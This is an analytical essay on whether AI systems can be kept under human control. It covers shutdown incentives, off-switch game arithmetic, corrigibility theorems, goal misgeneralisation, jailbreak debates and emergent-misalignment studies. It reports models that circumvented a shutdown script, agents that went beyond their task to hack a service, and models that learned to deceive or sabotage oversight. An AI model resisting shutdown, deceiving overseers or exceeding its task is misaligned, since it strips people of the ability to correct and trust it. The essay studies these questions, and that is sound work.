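These arguments go first from incomplete instructions to a wrong goal, and then from a wrong goal to a machine that nobody can stop. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that people are unable to specify a machine's objective completely and correctly. He also wrote that switching off a superintelligent machine won't work, because it will have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it. He gave a separate reason for this second claim, which is that whatever the objective is, the machine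 will fail at it if somebody switches it off. That reason is easy to lose when people shorten the argument.

### Writing down what people value

The classic illustration of the first step is Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner sees his mother trapped in a burning building and sets the pump to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If he adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule still permits other bad outcomes, because he also wants her to be healthy and untraumatised, and would prefer the family dog to survive. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

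He thinks a finite message could describe every judgment a person would make, so he doesn't rule out writing such a wish, but the message would be very long. *Complexity of value* states the thesis using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which it claims nobody could encode in one page of Python. It concedes that this can't be established without first settling on a theory of what moral judgments are. Its main argument is that the list has many items and few of them seem to have simple definitions.

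Großmann doubts that anyone can write the text for a different reason. There may be no single set of verdicts for it to match, because people disagree with one another, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change. AI may cause some of that change, for instance if years of living with AI agents make people more willing to let them act alone. A longer text would solve Yudkowsky's problem but not this one. Neither problem rules out a complete specification of a narrow job, and Großmann accepts that developers can specify some targets explicitly, such as a list of approved actions.

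The harm from leaving something out of an objective depends on how strongly the system optimises. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes a 2014 remark by Russell that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the other variables to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables. Suppose an AI divides 100 hectares between wheat and woodland, and its objective includes only wheat. If it has to plant as much wheat as possible, it will clear all the woodland. If it has to plant at least 60 hectares of wheat, it can leave anywhere from 0 to 40 hectares of woodland, and the objective gives it no reason to choose 0.

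*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this kind of doubt about Russell's remark, noting that it might not hold when the variables only need to take plausible values. The exception is an AI that minimises variance. An AI trying to be as certain as possible of its 60 hectares might still clear the woodland as insurance against a flood. So the first step is strong for an AI that maximises a broad objective, and much weaker for one that only has to do a limited job well enough.

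### From a wrong goal to a disabled switch

Yampolskiy hardly separates an AI having the wrong values from its being out of control. He writes that as long as a superintelligence's values differ from ours, "we are not in control and we are not safe." But an employer can still dismiss an employee who has different values. A pessimist who argues from different values to loss of control has to explain why the AI would prevent people from stopping it and how it would manage to.

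Yudkowsky's story contains a small explanation of this kind. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every objective automatically gives a huge negative value to outcomes in which somebody presses it. The designers hoped that this would make the pump avoid upsetting its owner. Instead, a flaming beam flattens the owner before he can reach the button. The objective penalised pressing the button rather than upsetting the owner, so killing him avoided the penalty as effectively as keeping him happy would have.

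Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, generalises the point to any machine that pursues a fixed objective. His argument, with its premises written out, is the best form of the pessimistic case:

1. People give a capable AI an objective that omits something they care about.
2. The AI treats this objective as final.
3. It would achieve the objective better if nobody interrupted it.
4. It is able to prevent interruption.
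5. So it will probably prevent people from stopping it.

Only the first premise is about incomplete instructions, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other three premises explain why the AI would resist being switched off. An AI with a perfect objective would have the same reason to guard against people who might switch it off by mistake. The incomplete instructions explain why the AI's resistance would be a disaster.

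Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the third premise. An AI may have many goals, and staying switched on can serve one while hindering another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe that destroyed humanity would also greatly set back many goals. A pessimist therefore needs evidence about all of the AI's goals and how it weighs them. Russell wants designers to make the second premise false by building machines that are uncertain about their objective.

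### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled such a machine in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is designed to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for her. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

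Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
- Deferring to a human who makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

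The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even if the human is fairly unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage over the next best option equals the expected benefit from the good case (here 6) or the expected harm from the bad case (here 8), whichever is smaller.

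The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as information. If it thought the switch worked at random, with even odds of being switched off, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and it would do better to switch itself off.

So even if nobody can write the objective down completely, it doesn't follow that nobody can switch the machine off. In this game the robot accepts correction because its instructions are incomplete. If it knew exactly what the action was worth, it would learn nothing from the human's decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

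### When the reason to defer disappears

The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and changes only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Deferring to a human who errs a fifth of the time | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
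|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | Never strictly best |

At 90 percent, the robot already prefers to bypass the human who errs a fifth of the time. At 100 percent, it is willing to defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any robot that is certain of the human's preferences. They don't regard every such case as a failure, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

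However, a robot's confidence can be misplaced. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with examples in which the robot is uncertain about one thing and wrong about another. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences, which the robot is uncertain about. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 as +54. A robot with this bug takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The bug and the unfavourable preferences coincide 5 percent of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. Since neither action is ever worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she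 does.

Adding an ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more from continuing than from stopping. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. This gives her control even though the objective is still wrong. She loses that control if the robot can find a route on which the command doesn't apply.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already given a cruder example. Suppose an AI has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about which drug to use.

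Uncertainty about the objective therefore protects people only against mistakes that the AI considers possible. A pessimist can add that an AI that learns from people will become more certain over time, so it will have less reason to defer to them. That does no harm if it has learned the right objective, but people want an off switch for when it hasn't.

### Writing corrigibility down

Designers could try to specify corrigibility directly instead of hoping that it follows from uncertainty. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, do nothing to prevent anyone from pressing it, do nothing to cause anyone to press it, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal task.

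Finding an objective that satisfies this list is hard. The obvious attempt is to score the agent on its task if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed score c for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give up some of its score to prevent the press if c is too low, and to cause it if c is too high.

For example, suppose the agent gets 100 points for completing the task, or c points if someone presses the button, and there is an even chance of a press. If it does nothing, it expects 50 + 0.5c points. By deceiving the programmers, it can reduce the chance of a press to 10 percent, but it then gets only 95 points for the task. Its expected score becomes 0.9 × 95 + 0.1c, which is higher than doing nothing whenever c is below 88.75. A similar deception that raises the chance to 90 percent gives a higher expected score whenever c is above 101.25.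 The agent leaves the button alone only if c lies between those values, a range of 12.5 points. If deception lowers the task score by 0.1 points instead of 5, the range shrinks to 0.25 points.

Setting c to exactly 100 makes the agent indifferent to the button, but an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. Carey points out that it will dismantle the button if it can reuse the parts for even a trivial gain.

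Later results are mixed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements across a class of problems in which the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward, which is a reason to keep safety goals separate from the task reward and rank them above it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that meets six similar requirements, two of them only "with a high likelihood". The paper also assumes that the agent's ordinary reward gives it no incentive concerning the button.

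The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general theorem, which Thorstad sets out and criticises. Thornley considers agents that can make it more or less likely that someone presses the button. He assumes that their preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that they care only about what follows, not about whether they have tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

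Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat whatever it picks up on a walk but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI that hears an urgent request to shut down should conclude that carrying on may be disastrous, and if it cares about human wishes, it won't be indifferent to defying them. This is a good reply if the AI is roughly well-meaning. It is less persuasive to someone who accepts the first step of the pessimistic argument, because people most need the off switch when the AI's concern for their wishes has gone wrong. Thorstad answers that an AI might not always do what we want but still care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The remaining dispute is about how wrong the AI's goal is likely to be.

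One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to build an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents in simple grid games to choose at random between game lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within the length they got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, but an indifferent agent can collect far fewer coins than an ordinary one. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100, while an indifferent one averages 50.5. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit, and doubts that developers should accept such large losses before they have better evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

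*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, partly because that goal is easier to define than the alternatives. An AI with access to its own off button would press it. If it can't reach the button, it has an incentive to make people press it, and might do deliberate harm to achieve this. Soares and colleagues found the same incentive when c is too high.

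Even "shut down" needs some definition. *Human Control* (2023) treats an agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events. For example, an agent might stop giving orders while programs it started earlier keep running. Still, defining a safe stop for a particular system is a far smaller job than writing down a complete human morality.

### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy tries to prove that safe control is impossible even under what he calls explicit control, where a machine follows orders almost literally. His example is the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it violates the order, and if it disobeys, it also violates the order, so he concludes that it is uncontrolled either way. He compares the order to Gödel's unprovable sentence and to the liar paradox.

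The paradox does show that no machine can carry out every order someone can phrase. This limit comes from the orders, so it applies equally to a soldier or a lift. A lift can be under control even though it can't go up and down at the same time.

To control a machine, people need some intervention that works, but they don't need the machine to be able to obey every possible order. "Disobey!" is a contradictory order, but a machine that responds to it with an error message is no harder to switch off. "Stop" contains no contradiction, and cutting the power doesn't require an order.

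In a footnote, Yampolskiy allows a longer version, "disobey my orders". If this refers only to later orders, the paradox disappears, but a machine that complied would be dangerous because it would ignore a later "Stop!" Designers can avoid this by ensuring that no order can cancel the stop command. The machine would then refuse one kind of order, making it slightly less obedient but easier to control.

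### Values that machines learn

Optimists often reply that nobody needs to write human values down, because machines can learn them. Matthew Barnett argued this carefully in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* in October 2023. He defined the value identification problem as producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He argued that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had presented this as a major difficulty, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had shown it to be easier than they thought. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function.

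Barnett said explicitly that he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them. He thought the complexity of value shows that an AI has to learn values instead of having programmers enter them by hand, and that we can infer little from this about whether alignment is hard.

Yudkowsky responded in a note he added to his story in May 2024. He wrote that the story is about how much information it takes to make a superintelligence want the right thing, and that he never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people value. Nate Soares, whom Barnett quotes, had similarly said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and less of it is choosing the goal.

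An AI can know what people want and not act on it, as when OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task to hack Hugging Face. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as it would in a person. He adds that the ease of aligning GPT-4 doesn't immediately imply that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

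The learned function may also become less reliable when a system optimises it strongly. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which systems optimised a learned stand-in for what people wanted. Stronger optimisation at first improved the true result and then made it worse. A function that agrees with ordinary people about ordinary outcomes may misjudge the strange ones that a powerful optimiser would search for. Barnett's standard of being about as good as a human doesn't rule this out, although he has a fair point that Yudkowsky's story seems to require only the judgments already in the owner's head.

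Barnett's argument is more useful for controlling an AI than for giving it a final goal. A run-time monitor has to recognise harmful actions, and nobody can list them all. A model that can usually tell whether an action is harmful partly solves this problem, provided that the supervised AI can't search for actions that the monitor wrongly approves.

### Right instructions, wrong goal

Even if the specification is correct, the system may not follow it, because training selects for behaviour in the training situations, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour there. Großmann uses the standard term, goal misgeneralisation, for cases in which a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

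The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Although the written goal was complete, the agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

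This counts against the optimistic assumption that if we write down the right objective, the system will pursue it. It doesn't show that people lose control, since anyone could have closed the game.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár connected the idea to shutdown in a theorem that Thorstad also examines. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has visited, and that every goal consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. They consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, each goal that favours shutting down has an equally likely counterpart that favours carrying on. The chance that the agent chooses to shut down is therefore at most a half, and falls as the number of other options grows.

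Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Models would be useless outside training if they didn't apply what they had learned to new cases. The CoinRun agent did this too, but it had learned the wrong lesson. People have to test what a system has learned about shutdown, and the tests need to separate goals that led to the same behavior in training, as moving the coin did for the CoinRun agent.

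### Rules for cases that the rules don't settle

Developers who publish rules for their models have stopped trying to cover every case. In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five broad values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Under the new version, an instruction is ordinarily the best evidence of what someone wants, which is close to how the robot in the off-switch game treats the human's choice. OpenAI still sets firm limits and keeps the models under human oversight.

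Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also contains more explanation than rules, though it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgment, because training may have given it mistaken values that it can't detect. The company expected its text and training to contain errors, and treated this as a reason to keep the model correctable.

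Both companies leave much of the intended behaviour to the model's judgment and try to be firm about oversight. That makes sense if oversight is easier to specify than human values. But the model learns both its judgment and its respect for oversight in training, so either can misgeneralise.

A 2026 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, found that clearer instructions could make models much less likely to circumvent shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of trials. They had been told to finish the problems, but not that shutdown took priority. When the researchers added an instruction to comply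 with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Much of what looked like self-preservation was therefore a response to incomplete instructions, and people could correct it by completing the instructions. Grok 4's remaining 2 percent resistance rate shows that even an explicit priority doesn't guarantee compliance. The shutdown also threatened only the completion of a list of maths problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about an AI whose training has given it a strong reason to continue.

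## Arguments from the power to modify an AI to its good behaviour

Adding a sentence about shutdown to a model's instructions is one of the weakest ways a developer can influence it. Developers can also change the numbers that make up the model, choose everything it learns from, and run it again from the same starting point as often as they like. In 2023 the machine learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that these powers make AI much easier to control than people are. Their argument resembles Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, but it is far more careful.

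### The case for easy control

Pope compares how people influence one another with how developers influence AI. Both can use prompting, his term for offers, threats, arguments and anything else that works through what the other party perceives, but a developer can try thousands of prompts on an AI that remembers none of the earlier attempts. Both can also use training, but a school controls a small part of what a pupil experiences and can't choose what the pupil's brain learns from it, while a developer chooses the AI's data, its objective and the reward for each action. Developers can also intervene directly in an AI's internal activity as it runs. The nearest human equivalent Pope gives is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable.

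He adds that controlling AI is easier to research than controlling people, because an experimenter can restore an AI to its exact original state before the next trial and an AI has no legal right to refuse. A method that costs $50 million would be uneconomical for controlling one person but could be a bargain for an AI that runs as many copies.

Belrose and Pope developed the argument in an essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can see and change every part of them. Developers can use gradient descent, the standard training method, on an AI but not on a brain. It calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error on the training examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes much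 of the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Sam Marks accepted most of these advantages, though he disagreed with the essay's conclusions in a comment on Byrnes's post. But the advantages are means of control, and people can have those means and still get bad behaviour. To conclude that an AI will behave well, we must also assume that developers know which changes produce good behaviour, that they will find out in time if they chose badly, and that whoever holds these powers wants good behaviour.

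Pope doesn't assume the last of these. His post was partly a warning that very controllable AI would let governments, companies and rich individuals turn money directly into loyal intelligence, and that societies might never recover from the resulting concentration of power.

### Whose control a jailbreak shows

Pessimists often cite jailbreaks as evidence that developers can't control their models. Belrose and Pope answer that a jailbreak is a way of controlling an AI. Pope describes a contest in which developers train a model to refuse insults, users find a prompt that gets insults out of it, and developers train it again. The model typically follows whichever technique someone applied last. He writes that inferring from this that AI is intrinsically hard to control is like watching table tennis and inferring that the ball has an intrinsic tendency to reverse direction.

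Marks replied that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever anyone typed, and that a user could defeat this aim with a little effort. Another commenter defended the essay by arguing that a human is still in control because a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

Both sides are right, but about control by different people. Jailbreaks are good evidence against the claim that today's models resist everybody. But the fact that someone controls a model doesn't imply that the people responsible for it do. Similarly, a car that anyone can start with a screwdriver is easy to drive, but also easy to steal.

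Pope's own observation makes this worse for developers. If the last technique applied usually determines the model's behaviour, then the user usually determines it, because the user prompts the model after training has finished. A developer who hosts the model can still intervene after the user by filtering its answers or closing the account, but one who has published the weights can't.

### Access and understanding

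Byrnes was tired of the argument over whether AI models are white boxes or black boxes, and proposed dropping both terms and accepting two facts. Developers can read and adjust every weight in a language model, but it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why the model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" to some prompt. By contrast, aircraft designers can usually explain fairly quickly why their plane pitches to the left in thin air.

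Nate Soares made a similar point in a brief reply to the essay. He thought that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that slow research into what they mean undermined that hope. He also expected people to learn enough about the insides of these systems to build more capable ones before they learned enough to align them.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument. He said that "white box" referred to the method of optimisation, and that gradient descent gives better control than external rewards and punishments even if the person using it has no idea how the system works internally. Within limits, this is a good reply, because someone can hold a chaotic population steady without knowing its equation if they know which way a small change will push it. Gradient descent provides that kind of local knowledge for billions of weights at once.

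But gradient descent controls only the quantity it measures, which is the error on the training examples. Marks worried about an AI that learns to value a press of the thumbs-up button instead of the human's happiness, when the two have always gone together. A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difficulty. It gives each situation the score

a × H + b × B

where H is 1 if the human is happy and B is 1 if someone has pressed the button, and each is otherwise 0. The developers want the score to equal H. In every training example H and B are the same, so when both are 1 the squared error is

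(a + b − 1)²

If training starts with both weights at 0, it raises them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. If it starts at a = 0 and b = 1, it changes nothing because the error is already zero. If an unhappy person then presses the button, the right score is 0, but the first model gives 0.5 and the second gives 1.

Belrose and Pope make a stronger claim about gradient descent, in a passage Byrnes quotes. They write that if an AI is secretly planning to kill someone, training will tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and use it for something that improves performance. Developers can add a similar pressure against unhelpful circuitry to the example with a small penalty on a² + b². Training then moves the second model from b = 1 to roughly a = b = 0.5. The penalty reduces b but doesn't bring it to zero, because relying equally on both signals fits the examples with the smallest penalty.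 To reach a = 1 and b = 0, the developers need examples in which an unhappy person presses the button, so someone has to think of that case or come across it.

With two weights, they could also read b and set it to zero. Interpretability research aims to make the equivalent possible for large models by working out what their internal activity means. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Byrnes's post, doubted that explaining an answer such as "apple" would take decades. He expected a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools within ten years, provided that developers didn't keep switching to designs that made the earlier research irrelevant. Until people have such tools, they can set any weight in a large model to zero but usually can't tell which weights do what b does.

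Even the broad causes of a model's behaviour can surprise the people who trained it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining on large amounts of data and from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for what it does, seemed to contribute little, contrary to the team's expectations. The team could check this by applying SFT to a model that had only been pretrained. The ability to run such experiments is the advantage that Belrose and Pope describe, and the team needed to run one because it could not work out the answer from access to the model alone.

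### Narrow training with broad effects

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues is the best-studied test of whether developers know what a change will do. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The requests didn't ask for flawed code, and the examples contained nothing about people or politics. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed broadly misaligned preferences on unrelated subjects. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

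How often it happened depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was about 20 percent on eight questions chosen afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour, and about 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model received only scores for its own answers rather than examples of bad ones.

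The researchers then tried to reverse the effect of the insecure code by training the misaligned GPT-4o model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

The effect was unforeseen but easy to correct, which supports Pope and Belrose's argument. The developers needed to notice the effect and have a second batch of training to counteract it, but they did not need to predict what the insecure code would do.

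The correction wasn't complete, though. On a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was no longer broadly malicious, but it was still more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the narrow fault that had started the broader misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light training can fix every type.

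Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a way to avoid the problem rather than repair it. They trained twelve openly available models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds for each, and compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. One was about what the speaker would do after someone they trusted betrayed them. The DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

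Only two of the twelve models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one. Copies saved during training showed that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40, when its general behaviour was still no worse than the secure version's. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill.

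A developer could not have applied this as a simple rule, because the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. "Safe" also meant only that the tests found no statistically significant difference. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one, so the ordinary tests had probably missed some misalignment that was already there.

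Pope had written that OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 became more controllable and more robust as they grew. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67, and that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more. Their sample was only thirteen models, and the second pattern may only mean that some models respond more strongly to any fine-tuning. Even that would complicate the optimistic case, because a model that responds strongly to training is easy to spoil by accident as well as easy to correct.

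The effect has become somewhat easier to forecast. Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the altered models. The feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests showed no misalignment at that level. Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards.

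Forecasts of this kind still rest on patterns that have no agreed explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly, and cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds. This may partly explain why results differ so much between studies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in every model and subject it tested, at rates from about 17 to 35 percent, while most of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed no consistent effect.

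### Penalties and rewards that missed

If developers can find the internal feature behind a bad trait, they might penalise that feature during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two attempts by other researchers. In one, a penalty on the features linked to misalignment worked at first, but by the second pass through the data the misalignment had returned despite the penalty. In the other, the model came to represent the trait along internal directions that the penalty didn't cover. Anyone who watched only the penalised direction could then wrongly conclude that the trait had gone, so a correction can damage the evidence people need to decide whether to make another. Blocking the relevant directions outright worked better, and the misalignment had not returned after a second pass.

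Rewards can also fail to produce good behaviour, because people can reward only what looks good to them. Marks objected to Belrose and Pope that if the reward systematically favours looking good to evaluators over being good, no helpful tendency in how neural networks learn will correct for it. He feared that an AI might learn to slip in subtle errors that trick its overseers into giving too high a score, or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. Training would favour such tricks only once the model could perform them well, so they might appear suddenly as models grow.

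In an early study of a related problem, Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight. One such model scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment, so that test alone would not have revealed the change. Misalignment is easier to notice when a model gives openly harmful advice, such as recommending bank robbery. The researchers still caught the change because they ran other tests and looked inside the model, where the "toxic persona" feature had become more active.

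### One generation helping to control the next

All these experiments involved models whose answers people could check. To extend their case to superhuman AI, Belrose and Pope argue that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this process seems able to continue indefinitely.

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, thought that this inference works if each generation can make the next one aligned in a fairly strong sense, but not clearly if "control" means something weaker, such as enough monitoring and auditing to get useful work out of the next generation without a catastrophe. In his counterexample, every AI smarter than humans only pretends to be aligned, and turns on people once it has tasks that they would find extremely hard to oversee. Weak control could succeed for several generations and then fail when the AIs get such tasks. The inference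 uses "control" for both properties, but only the stronger one passes from each generation to the next.

Errors can also accumulate. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of making the next one trustworthy, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is about 90 percent, and for fifty steps about 61 percent. The process can therefore continue "indefinitely" only if the risk shrinks along the way. If it starts at 1 percent and halves with every generation, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Better tools and AI researchers might achieve that, but the systems they have to check are getting more capable too, and the essay gives no reason to expect the tools to outpace them by enough. Marks asked for a concrete proposal on this point and suspected that it was the biggest source of disagreement with Belrose and Pope.

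Time is another constraint. Greenblatt imagined that handling AIs one step beyond human level might take as much work as 300 of the best safety researchers could do in 500 years. If developers paused for two years at the critical point, AI would have to speed up the research 250-fold. He was still somewhat optimistic, given a delay of one to three years.

Soares raised a different doubt, which applies even if people use all their access to build a theory of how artificial minds work. They will have tested the theory only on systems that couldn't overpower anyone, and it will have to hold the first time a system can. He compared this with Newtonian mechanics, which had passed every test until physicists applied it at very high energies. People usually respond to a failed theory by studying the failure and trying again, but he doubted that they would survive to do so in this case. His argument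 is about irreversibility, and it is strongest if the dangerous abilities arrive together. If they arrive gradually, developers will see smaller failures first, as they have with emergent misalignment.

### Restoring an earlier state

Much of the optimistic case remains. Developers have more ways to influence an AI than anyone has to influence a person, and some of these, such as rerunning the same test after changing one detail, have no human equivalent. The most useful for control may be the ability to restore an earlier version of the AI.

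Suppose a company's AI learns on the job for 300 days, and the company saves a copy every week, which gives it about 43 copies. On day 300 someone discovers that the AI has begun to falsify its reports. If the company has a test that reveals the fault, and the fault persisted once it had appeared, the company can test a copy from the middle, discard half the range and repeat. Six tests are enough to find the last copy without the fault. The company can then go back to using that copy, whereas it couldn't restore a dishonest human accountant to an earlier state.

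Byrnes questions how far this advantage will extend to future systems. Today's language models mostly keep the same weights while people use them, but he expects that thinking and learning will permanently change the most powerful AI, as they change a brain. Once such an AI has read the morning newspaper, he writes, it is no longer the system that anyone tested. He asked Belrose and Pope to say that their essay wouldn't apply to AI trained very differently from current language models.

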